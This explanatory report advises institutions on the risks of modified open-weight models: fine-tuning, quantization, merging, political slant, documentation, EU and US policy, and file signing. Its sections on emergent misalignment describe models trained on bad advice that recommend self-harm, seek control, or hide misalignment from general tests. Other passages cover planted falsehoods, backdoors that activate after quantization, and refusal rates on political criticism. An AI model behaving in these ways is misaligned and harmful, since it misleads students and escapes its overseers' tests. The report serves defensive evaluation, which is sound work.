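Another option is to change the training answers. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) broke the answers in a set of 3,468 conversations into single claims. An AI model wrote five questions for each factual claim, and the base model, Qwen 3 4B, answered each question twice. They then removed from the training answers the factual claims that the base model could not recall consistently, which were about a fifth of the total.

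The resulting model was more reliable but less informative. In answers about 500 people, places and other subjects, a fact-checking program could support 84.2% of its claims, up from 76.6% with ordinary fine-tuning. The number of supported claims fell from 8,059 to 6,157, and refusals rose from 2 to 55. When asked for 500 short biographies, the model refused 252 times. An older, simpler filter raised the share of supported claims to 81.2% without reducing their number, so a university may prefer it for common subjects.

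Teaching a model to admit ignorance involves a similar trade-off, with fewer right answers but also fewer wrong ones. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to questions the model didn't know with "I don't know", it answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. That is about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones per 100 questions, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong without the change. For students who take answers as true, the model that admits ignorance is clearly better.

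Becker and colleagues go further and call fine-tuning a poor way to add knowledge in general. They favor retrieval, which gives the model the relevant documents when a user asks a question. The model would then not need fine-tuning on the lecturer's archive notes.

### Bad advice that spreads

Training a model on wrong answers can change its behavior beyond the subject of those answers. As *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) recounts, Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that fine-tuning on one narrow subject can make a model broadly misaligned, a result known as emergent misalignment. Such a model gives harmful answers to questions unrelated to its training, for instance by recommending self-harm.

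The first experiments used computer code with security flaws. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) extends the result to advice. The researchers had GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, education and science. They obtained a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one to each question. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the wrong answers from any one field made it misaligned well beyond that field. The subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than the obviously wrong ones, which is a problem for anyone who plans to screen training data by reading it.

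The misalignment comes from the training data, not from fine-tuning as such. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) cites work showing that harmless versions of the same datasets do not cause comparable misalignment. It also cites replications in several model families, some with the smallest possible LoRA adapters. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, whereas models trained on incorrect advice recommend harmful things directly.

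The effect is much weaker in some mixtures. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B separately on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. Half of each training set was ordinary conversations. Of the six models, only Qwen3-8B trained on risky financial advice became clearly misaligned, at a rate of 18% (±8 points). The rate was negligible in both models trained on bad medical advice.

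Those low rates may be less reassuring than they look. *Knowingly Wrong* reports a 2026 finding that diluting the bad data, or fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, can hide the misalignment from general tests, even though it still appears on prompts that resemble the training data. A model trained on diluted bad medical data might pass a general test and still give dangerous answers to a nursing student.

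Correct course notes carry little risk of this kind. The risk is greater if a university trains on old discussion forums or unmarked student work, where wrong answers are mixed with right ones. One study described in *Knowingly Wrong* found that training even on mathematics problems with invalid solutions made a model more likely to behave maliciously. The same caution applies to a derivative model downloaded from a hub if its publisher does not identify the training examples.

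### Rounding and averaging

Quantization can change a model's answers without any training. Suppose the weights in one block run from −0.30 to 0.30. At 4 bits, the converter rounds each weight to one of 16 values spaced 0.04 apart, which moves it by up to 0.02. At 8 bits there are 256 values, and no weight moves by more than about 0.0012. Many of these rounding errors cancel out, but the rest shift the scores the software uses to pick the next token.

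A shift matters only when the leading scores are close. If the model gives Bellinzona a score of 12 and Lugano a score of 9, Bellinzona is about 20 times as likely at temperature 1, and narrowing the gap by 0.4 makes no practical difference. If the scores are 10.2 and 10.0, the odds are 55 to 45, and the same shift makes Lugano the more likely answer.

The loss should therefore be negligible for facts that a model knows firmly and larger for those it barely knows. The second group probably includes many local facts and many facts asked about in languages that were rare in the training text. An average score on a general English benchmark can easily miss the loss on both. The Münster team's description of the loss as marginal therefore does not show how well the university's own copies answer questions in German. Ticino would also need figures for its own model, tested in Italian at the bit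 width it runs.

Merging is harder to reason about. If two derivatives of the same base W have weights W + D₁ and W + D₂, their average is W + ½D₁ + ½D₂, so each modification enters at half strength. A correction in one derivative may become too weak to change the answer, while part of the damage from the other remains. Each layer also works on the output of the layers before it, so halving a change in the weights need not halve its effect on an answer. Someone therefore has to test the merged model itself on the questions.

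### Slant from the original developer

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has tested models for the slant that the GWDG warns about. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party as the American ones did. iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models* reports that the test had 190 questions.

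The rates were modest and varied by language. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. A German university whose students write in German or English should expect a rate closer to 5%, though CAISI did not publish a figure for German.

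CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a larger set of questions. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* puts the model's agreement with party talking points at about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, with very little in Spanish or Arabic. These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones because the questions had changed. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, covers only capability and cost, so it doesn't help an institution judge the slant of DeepSeek's current generation.

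#### How far to trust these tests

CAISI has a political assignment. The US government's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and NIST published the first results with a statement by the Secretary of Commerce that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". This does not make the results wrong, but a test built from one government's narratives cannot show whether a model favors another government's narratives.

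Commercial interests affect other measurements. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports a test by the German AI company Aleph Alpha on 967 sensitive topics, in which models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers only 17% to 41% of the time. In October 2026, two companies that publish modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models published measurements of censorship and uneven code security in Qwen. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) found no outside replication of either result by November 1.

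Badly chosen questions can also inflate the results. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of an existing set of 1,156 prompts on topics sensitive in China. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful, so a refusal was weak evidence of Chinese censorship.

The researchers built a better prompt set by keeping only prompts that DeepSeek R1 censored and three Western models did not consider harmful. This left 10,030 prompts in English. In 97% of cases, R1 gave a stock answer in praise of China instead of refusing, so a tester who counted only refusals would have missed the censorship. The researchers found no censorship when they asked R1 to summarize or translate texts on the same topics.

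Results from the same prompts give context for the GWDG's older warning about DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B. DeepSeek made this model by training Llama on R1's output, but Naseh and colleagues found that it refused or gave a stock answer to only 0.15% of the prompts, about 15 in all. Most of R1's overt censorship had not carried over, though their count could have missed subtler bias.

Censorship can easily carry over from one model to another, however. When Naseh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 ordinary examples and 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan, it gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its scores in mathematics and science barely changed. Someone who fine-tunes a model on another model's answers without reading them could produce the same result by accident.

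#### Models from other countries

Some Chinese models criticize the Chinese government. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of questions to Chinese, American and other models for the testing company Vals AI. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, and listed the evidence.

American models show the slant too. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers asked models the same political questions in Chinese and English. GPT-4o's Chinese answer was more favorable to China's leaders and institutions than its English answer 84% of the time, and Claude Opus's was 88.2% of the time. The researchers attribute this to state media in the training text. To test this, they trained Meta's Llama 2 13B on 6,400 state-scripted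 news items, after which it gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than before in nearly 80% of cases. A slant can arise this way without anyone at Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic intending it.

Osmonbekov also reports that Meta's Oversight Board tested ten commercial models. On average, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about five freer countries. Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick wrote every requested protest flyer against Donald Trump and King Charles but none against Xi Jinping or the king of Thailand. Two other models refused no requests. Testing the particular model in the languages its users write is therefore more reliable than judging it by its developer's nationality.

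### Did R1 1776 remove the slant?

In early 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek R1 meant to be free of Chinese censorship. Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and trained the model further on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company did not disclose where the new answers came from.

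The Hugging Face page for Perplexity's *R1 1776* calls the model "unbiased, accurate, and factual". It cites a test of more than 1,000 questions, in which people and AI models judged whether answers were evasive or sanitized. It also reports that mathematics and reasoning scores matched those of the original R1, but none of these tests measures whether the new answers are true.

Naseh and colleagues tested R1 1776 on 10,030 English prompts. It didn't refuse or give a stock answer to any of them, so the overt censorship had gone, at least in English. For 600 of the prompts, they compared its answers with ones they had managed to get from the original R1. Two OpenAI models judged which answer was more accurate. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1's answer in 58% of cases and o3 did so in 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly said that the dissident Qin Yongmin was a student leader in the Tiananmen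 protests and that he co-wrote the manifesto Charter 08.

AI judges make mistakes, and a preference in 58% of pairs does not measure how many errors either model made. Still, the margin is too large to be chance in 600 comparisons. It also fits what happens when modifiers train a model on facts that are new to it, although nobody has shown that this is why R1 1776 got worse.

The evidence from requests in Chinese is less favorable. A developer known as xlr8harder found that R1 1776 refused many of them, according to BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*. He suspected that the training had not generalized across languages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an American model, was also less willing to answer in Chinese than in English.

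Perplexity therefore removed the visible problem in English, but probably made the model somewhat less accurate. Its own results apply only to the version it tested. The Perplexity page links to 12 quantized versions, 11 further fine-tunes and a merged model, any of which may answer differently.

### Signs and first tests

An institution can test for each of these faults by asking the model a list of questions, though a short list can reveal large effects but may miss small ones.

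| Cause | How it shows | Cheapest test |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on facts new to the model | Wrong answers to questions that the base model gets right, especially about similar names | Put questions that the base model answers correctly, and that the training data do not cover, to the derivative |
| Fine-tuning on bad advice | Harmful answers on unrelated subjects, or only on prompts that resemble the training data | Ask for advice on everyday subjects, then repeat the questions in the style of the training data |
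| Quantization | Answers that differ from the full-precision model's, most likely on obscure facts | Ask both copies the same local and specialist questions at temperature 0, in every language that users write |
| Merging | Errors that one or both of the original models do not make | Ask the merged model and the originals the same questions |
| Slant from the original developer | Refusals, stock phrases, or answers that change with the language | Ask the same contested questions in several languages, and compare with models from other countries |

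## Choosing a model: records of origin and who is responsible

To compare a derived model with its base model, a tester needs a record of which base model was used. To write prompts that imitate the training data, the tester needs a description of that data. Choosing a model therefore starts with reading its documentation, and on a model hub the uploader writes nearly all of it.

### The paperwork

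A buyer usually begins with the model card, the page that a hub displays next to the files. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as a short account of what a model is for, how its makers tested it and where it performs badly. On Hugging Face, only the uploader vouches for the card, and many uploaders leave it empty. Liang, Rajani and colleagues found in *What's documented in AI?* (2024) that fewer than half of the models on the site had a card in 2022, although those models drew about 90% of downloads. Most cards described the training, but fewer than one in five had anything on limitations or evaluation.

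Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg found that model cards get shorter with each generation of derivative models and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. The buyer of a fifth-generation model therefore usually has less documentation to read than the buyer of an earlier one.

Uploaders can name the base model in the header of the model card and add whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy. Hugging Face does not check whether the entry is true. It is hard to count how often uploaders omit it, because the entry is also blank for models trained from scratch, which have no base model.

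The publisher's name doesn't reliably show which model a fine-tuned model descends from. *Models Don't Have Passports*, a study that uses a provenance tool from the network company Cisco, points out that some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models descend from Alibaba's Qwen, while others started from Meta's Llama or from NVIDIA's own weights. Buyers can find this in the public documentation, but those who look only at the name may believe that an American company trained the whole model.

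The license sets out what the institution may do with the files. The American law firm Cooley warns in *Unlocking the Weights* that open-weight licenses are increasingly custom-made. Some restrict commercial use or the number of users, and some forbid using a model's output to train a competitor. A university that plans to fine-tune a model and share the result needs permission for both.

Someone who modifies a model cannot grant rights that the original developer withheld, but many uploaders release modified models under looser licenses anyway. Laufer and colleagues found that licenses drift from restrictive to permissive as models are successively modified, often in breach of the original terms. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers dropped restrictive clauses in 35.5% of cases when they used a model in an application. Dropping such clauses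 can also remove evidence of which model a derivative came from. Meta's license for Llama 3.1, for example, requires the names of derivatives to begin with "Llama".

Developers differ most in what they disclose about training data. In comments to a US agency, Microsoft (2024) described openness as a gradient that depends on whether the developer publishes the data and code as well as the weights, and on what restrictions apply to their use. Some developers publish only the weights, others also describe their data sources, and a few publish enough for an outsider to repeat the training. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with meaningful information about their training data fell from about 79% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

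Cooley explains that EU law requires even developers of open-source general-purpose models to publish at least a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template covers the main collections and the most heavily used web domains, not individual documents. A buyer could learn from the summary that a developer used a particular forum, but not that 250 posts there were poisoned. The summary also covers only the developer's own training, not anything a modifier added later.

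An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a model's components, with their versions, licenses and digital fingerprints. For the SauerkrautLM model that the GWDG once ran, the list would include Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, VAGOsolutions' training data and any later compression. SPDX and CycloneDX, two established formats for software inventories, have fields for these entries. Whoever compiles the list is responsible for its accuracy, and a program that fills it in from the model card will omit anything the card omits. Hugging Face does not require a bill of materials, so an institution will usually have to write its own.

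Evaluation reports give test scores, usually from tests the publisher ran. NVIDIA, for example, includes data from its own risk evaluations in its model cards. Independent reports like CAISI's cover only a few famous models. A buyer should also check which file was tested, because someone who uploads a quantized copy can repeat the original's scores without testing the copy.

### Three candidates for one job

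Suppose a university wants a study assistant for ancient history in German and English. It is considering Apertus, Google's Gemma, and a fine-tuned Gemma from an account nobody on the staff knows. The fine-tuned version scores three points higher than Google's original on a history benchmark.

Apertus has by far the best records. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, its developers published the weights, the training code, documentation of the datasets and snapshots saved during training, all under a license that permits educational and commercial use. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, and 40% of the data is not in English. If the assistant makes an odd claim about Roman concrete, staff can search the training texts for its source. They cannot read all the texts in advance, because that would take one person several hundred thousand working years.

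EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* reports that Current AI, an international partnership building a public alternative to commercial AI, chose Apertus after comparing open-weight models on provenance, openness, governance and languages. These criteria don't include accuracy, so the university would still have to test how accurately Apertus answers questions about ancient history. A large company's newer model may well be more accurate.

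Google identifies itself as Gemma's developer and has a reputation to lose. Many other institutions run the same files, so a widespread fault has a fair chance of being discovered. These are good reasons to choose Gemma, but outsiders cannot inspect its training data and have to rely on Google's description of it.

The unknown modifier's version has a better score, and the improvement may be real. Artificialy's fine-tuning improved Apertus on the company's own translation benchmark, and careful training on history could likewise improve Gemma. But three points on a 500-question benchmark is 15 questions, and a modifier could gain them by training on the benchmark itself. A good score also would not rule out a planted falsehood, since the PoisonGPT edit barely changed a benchmark score.

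Students will believe the tool's answers, so 15 questions are too few to justify trusting an unknown account. If the uploader has published the training data, the university's better option is to read the data, download Gemma from Google and repeat the fine-tuning itself. It then gets any real improvement from the data without running a stranger's file.

### The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance

In October 2026, Microsoft and the chip company NVIDIA published joint guidance on this kind of decision. Scovetta (2026) introduced it for Microsoft in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* as a shared classification of risks with tests and controls. Markovic reports that it divides the risks into five categories (cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias) and 30 narrower types. A planted claim about Roman concrete would presumably belong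 under content, and DeepSeek's political slant under bias.

Microsoft and NVIDIA argue that open and closed models share many risks and differ mainly in who supplies the controls. The provider of a closed model often filters and monitors its use, whereas an open-weight model often comes only as files, and anyone who has them can change how the model behaves. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also warns that people can quickly and cheaply remove an open model's safeguards.

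Their central rule is to "establish provenance before behavior". An institution should first use a cryptographic signature to confirm that its file matches the published one, and only then test how the model behaves, because behavior tests cannot identify the file. A university that tests an unidentified copy for two weeks cannot tell whether other people's findings about the model apply to its copy. The tests could also miss a backdoor if nobody typed its trigger.

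The guidance does not rule out unsigned models, but Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organizations to record the integrity of such a file as an open risk. The entry could name the file, its source, the person who accepted it and the date of the next review. It does not make the model safer, but it keeps staff from treating a year without complaints as proof that the file is genuine.

NVIDIA and its partners released a set of tests called Model Risk Bench alongside the guidance. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) reports that some of the risks had no public test, so Scale built its own. Each test pairs a request that the model should refuse with a similar, legitimate one that it should carry out, so a model cannot do well by refusing everything. Scale then improved NVIDIA's scores with additional training, which it sells.

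Both publishers of the guidance make money from open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that NVIDIA benefits from every new model that creates demand for its chips. NVIDIA also develops open models and announced new ones on December 1. Microsoft offers NVIDIA's models on its Foundry platform (Microsoft, 2026) and charges for running open models. In August 2025, Directions on Microsoft (2025) listed a price of 60 cents per million output tokens for the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models.

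Both companies therefore gain if customers conclude that careful management makes open models safe enough. A rule that rates unsigned files lower also favors large publishers, which have the staff to sign their releases. Still, the advice is more believable than a general assurance of safety would be, because following it requires customers to do more work and to distrust files that arrive without proof.

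### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts most duties on the provider, the party that develops an AI model or system and offers it under its own name. A deployer, which uses a system under its own authority, has fewer duties. The Act also distinguishes the model from the system built on it. A university that downloads Gemma, builds a chatbot on it and gives the chatbot its own name is probably the provider of that system, even though Google remains the provider of the model.

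Fine-tuning can make someone the provider of a new model, but the threshold is high. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. A common estimate of training compute, in arithmetic operations, is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For the smaller Apertus this gives 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is a third of that, about 2.4 × 10²³. Training the model once on the 20 million tokens of documents that Slocum and colleagues used to plant one fact takes about 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 1/250,000 of the threshold.

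Someone who plants a falsehood this way would therefore not become the model's provider. Honest modifiers such as VAGOsolutions almost certainly do not become providers either, so a buyer cannot rely on EU law to get a training-data summary from them and has to ask for one.

The purpose of a system can matter more than any change to the weights. The Act classes four uses in education as high-risk:

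- deciding on admission or assigning people to institutions
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
- assessing what level of education a person should receive or can access
- watching for prohibited behavior during tests

The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include a chatbot that answers questions about Rome, but it probably includes a tutor that marks each answer and uses the result to choose the next exercise. There are exceptions for some narrow or preparatory tasks. An institution that gives a general chatbot a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system. For example, a university may take on a provider's duties when a faculty starts grading exams with the university's chatbot, even if nobody has modified the model.

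Those duties include managing risks, documenting the system, arranging human oversight, and stating the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on December 2, 2027 for the education uses and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

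### What English schools should ask for

England's Department for Education revised its standards for AI products, *Generative AI: product safety standards*, in January 2026. It wants products to filter harmful content throughout a conversation, alert staff to signs of danger, resist attempts to bypass their safeguards and protect pupils' data. It expects developers to test with a realistic range of users and to test again before releasing a new version.

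The 2026 revision added standards on learning and mental health. For instance, a product should not give complete answers by default or encourage a pupil to become emotionally dependent on it. The standards set no minimum accuracy for answers, so a product could meet them and still teach a false claim about Roman concrete.

The department wrote the standards mainly for companies that supply schools and colleges, and it holds those companies responsible for checking what comes from further up the supply chain. A school that downloads a model and builds its own tutor has no such company, so its staff would have to carry out the tests and answer complaints.

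### Who pays when an answer causes harm

Many commercial AI services offer an indemnity, a promise to cover certain legal claims against the customer. Cooley warns that institutions running a model themselves may have no such protection, either for copyright claims or for inaccurate, harmful or discriminatory answers. A developer that gives weights away receives no fee for carrying the risk and has no control over what the user does with them, so common open licenses such as Apache 2.0 supply the files "as is" and disclaim liability as far as the law allows.

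Paying a company to host the model can restore some protection, because the parties can negotiate a contract. Universities that reach open models through a shared service like the GWDG's can at least ask who is responsible for which faults. The developer is unlikely to intervene. When EPFL announced the chatbot built on Apertus, it said that it neither operates the chatbot nor manages its user data.

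The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. People can seek compensation under it for injury, damaged property and lost data. A patient harmed because a nursing student followed a model's dangerous advice might have a claim, but a student who lost marks over a wrong date would not.

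### The dispute over Chinese open models

In the United States, the debate is about a model's country of origin more than who modified it. On November 20, 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) explains that the committees also looked at whether companies had an affordable American alternative.

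In a seven-month investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee received classified briefings and questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They found that companies choose Chinese models for their price, performance and ease of customization, but that much of this use is hard to track. A company can rename a modified model and build it into another product without disclosing the model's origin.

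The chairmen compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. American carriers kept buying it after a congressional warning in 2012, and Congress later funded a $5 billion program to replace it. The comparison is weak in part because an institution can run a model on a server with no connection to the developer, which leaves the behavior stored in the weights as the main risk. Replacing a model can also be easy. The GWDG has repeatedly changed the models it offers, although a university that has built a model into its learning platform and website would have more to test.

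Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*, reports 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, creating an AI bill of materials, and testing Chinese models systematically. A bill of materials would be useful for models from any country. Banning models by country is harder to justify for a study assistant, since researchers have found political slant in American models too.

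Four months earlier, 25 companies and organizations had made the opposing case in an open letter. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reports more than 270 signatories by August 3. They include DoorDash, one of the companies that the House committees investigated. The signatories argue that open weights let universities and public institutions use advanced models without training their own, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions.

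The signatories also argue that openness can make AI safer because many people can examine the models, as they do with open-source software. This argument is only partly convincing, because nobody can read weights line by line like source code. But publishing the weights does allow independent testing, which is how outsiders could check Perplexity's claims about R1 1776. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) supports the letter but concedes that openness alone does not guarantee trust.

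Axios identifies Anthropic, which sells closed models, as the industry's clearest skeptic of open models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the most capable open models become harder to control because developers cannot revoke or update the weights after release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) makes the same point. The concern is mainly misuse, but the same limit also affects a university. If Google found a serious error in Gemma, it could publish a corrected version but could not repair the university's copy.

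The two American camps agree that modified versions of a model are difficult to trace, which is the problem that matters most to someone choosing a derivative. The letter's signatories acknowledge this even though they have strong commercial reasons to play it down.

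## Checking that the file is the one the developer published

Microsoft and NVIDIA advise identifying the file before testing it. To do this, an administrator needs a cryptographic hash and a digital signature, which software publishers have used for decades, and a newer format that adapts both to AI models.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. SHA-256, a common choice for models, produces a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. An administrator who has the hash of Google's file can therefore check a 100-gigabyte copy by hashing it and comparing the 64 characters, which would reveal even an edit as small as PoisonGPT's.

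The weak point of a hash check is the source of the hash. Hugging Face displays a large file's hash on the same site as the file, and if someone uploads a changed version, the site displays a new hash that matches it. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, explains that a stored hash shows only that the bytes haven't changed since someone stored the hash, not whether they were the right bytes to begin with.

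A signature ties the hash to a person or organization. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check signatures. A toy version of RSA, an older signature method, shows how the two fit together. Suppose the signer publishes the numbers 33 and 3, keeps the number 7 secret, and wants to sign a file whose hash is 4. The signer calculates:

signature = 4⁷ mod 33 = 16

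Here "mod 33" means the remainder after dividing by 33. Anyone can check the signature with the public numbers:

16³ mod 33 = 4

The result equals the hash, so the signature is valid. If someone changes the file and its hash becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4, so the check fails. The right signature for 5 would be 14. With numbers this small, a forger could find it by trial and error, but real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long.

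### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

A model is a folder of files, and all of them have to be right. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a signature format for such folders. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works:

1. The publisher's program calculates the hash of every file in the folder.
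2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, called the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the result as a small separate file.
4. The user's program recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates the procedure on Granite 3.2, a small IBM model. The check succeeded on the intact folder and failed after the demonstrator deleted one configuration file. Signing each file separately would be weaker, because users could then combine signed files from different versions.

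The demonstration also shows that anyone can sign a model, even one published by someone else. The demonstrator signed IBM's files with an ordinary user login, and the signature was valid. A user therefore has to specify whose signature the checking program should accept.

The manifest must cover the small files as well as the weights, because an attacker can change a model's answers by editing the small files. The tokenizer file links each token to a number. Someone who swapped the entries for "north" and "south" could make the software print one word when the model's output was the other. The chat template is the text that the software puts around each message before passing it to the model. An attacker could add a sentence to it saying that Roman concrete absorbs methane. The configuration file can name program files for the computer to run.

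#### Signing without a long-lived key

A publisher with a private key has to keep it secret for years, because anyone who copies it can sign anything in the publisher's name. Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, avoids this long-term secret with what it calls keyless signing. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the publisher logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that ties a new key to that account. The certificate is valid only long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log. The log entry shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid, so users can still check the signature years later.

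The log also lets Google find out if an intruder has signed a model in its name. Sigstore suggests that the log even prevents a dishonest employee from passing off a model as the company's official release. That holds only if someone at the company watches the log, and even then, a university that downloads the model before anyone reacts will see a valid signature.

### Who signs

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalog, NGC, since March 2025, and that this made NGC the first major model hub to offer signatures. There appears to be no published count of signed models on Hugging Face or among open-weight models as a whole. Sigstore has proposed that hubs check signatures at upload and display the result on the model's page, but in April 2025 Red Hat still described integration with Hugging Face as hypothetical.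 Many of the models an institution considers will probably have no signature.

### From download to verdict

Suppose a university chooses Meta's Llama 3.1 from NVIDIA's catalog, where the model's page has a "Signed" badge. The badge is only an image, so an administrator runs the check herself. She installs the free checking program and compares its hash with the expected one, as NVIDIA recommends, since a fake checker could approve anything. She then downloads the model (about 131 gigabytes), the signature file and NVIDIA's public certificate. The program checks the files and reports that verification succeeded.

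She now knows that NVIDIA signed these files and that nobody has altered them since. But Meta made the model, so she is also relying on NVIDIA to have copied Meta's release correctly. She still doesn't know whether the model's answers are true, because NVIDIA's signature would be just as valid if Meta had trained Llama to teach the methane story about Roman concrete.

Under NVIDIA's instructions, the administrator downloads the certificate from the same catalog as the model, so an intruder who controlled the catalog might be able to replace both. She should confirm the certificate through another channel and keep her own copy for later checks.

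### The quantized copy

The university's graphics processor has 48 gigabytes of memory, so the model won't fit. A third party on Hugging Face offers a 4-bit copy that is less than a third of the size. It is in GGUF, a popular format for running models locally. NVIDIA's signature doesn't cover this copy, because the new file's hash doesn't match any in NVIDIA's manifest.

The converter could sign the copy, but the signature would prove only who made it. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest converter can put an equally valid signature on a copy that contains a backdoor. To prove that the copy is faithful, somebody has to repeat the conversion from the original weights and get exactly the same file.

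Liu and Tsai measured how often publishers make this possible. They examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, and 198 contained usable weight files. For up to 148 of these, an outsider could obtain the original weights and any calibration data, which some converters use to decide which weights matter most. None of the 198 recorded the full software environment the converter ran in. The GGUF format has no field for it, and only 19 model cards named the release of llama.cpp, the usual conversion program.

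The environment matters because some processors and compilers round after each step of a calculation, while others round only at the end. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits will calculate 1.11 × 1.11 − 1.23 as 0 if it rounds the product to 1.23 before subtracting, but as 0.0021 if it rounds only at the end. During quantization, such small differences can change the scale chosen for a block of weights, so two conversions can produce different files even if nobody has tampered with either.

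Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories of Qwen models. They reproduced one using only the information on the model cards, and seven after they fixed the rounding behavior and copied the converter's exact choice of precision for each part of the model. The cards had given that choice only as a label such as "Q4_K_M". When Liu and Tsai recalculated one model's calibration data from the same text, the values were slightly different, and using them changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. A converter who wants others to check the work therefore has to publish the calibration file itself.

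A near match does not rule out tampering. In Liu and Tsai's tests, evenly scattered changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights could be indistinguishable from harmless differences between environments. In a model with 70 billion parameters, that would be about 140 million weights. Their statistical test also failed to detect a targeted edit to the part of the model that turns tokens into numbers.

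#### Three ways to proceed

The university can quantize the model itself. It starts from the files it has just verified, records the program release and settings, and signs the result with its own key so that other departments can check their copies. llama.cpp quantizes models on an ordinary processor. In the one model that Liu and Tsai tested, the standard measure of prediction error rose by 0.06% with the setting that makes results agree across machines, too little to distinguish from chance.

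Converting the file in-house means the university doesn't have to trust a stranger's conversion, but an attacker can still prepare full-precision weights that seem harmless and misbehave only after quantization. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) cites a success rate of 88.7% for an attack of this kind. Even an honest conversion would trigger the misbehavior, so the university has to test the quantized copy as well as the original.

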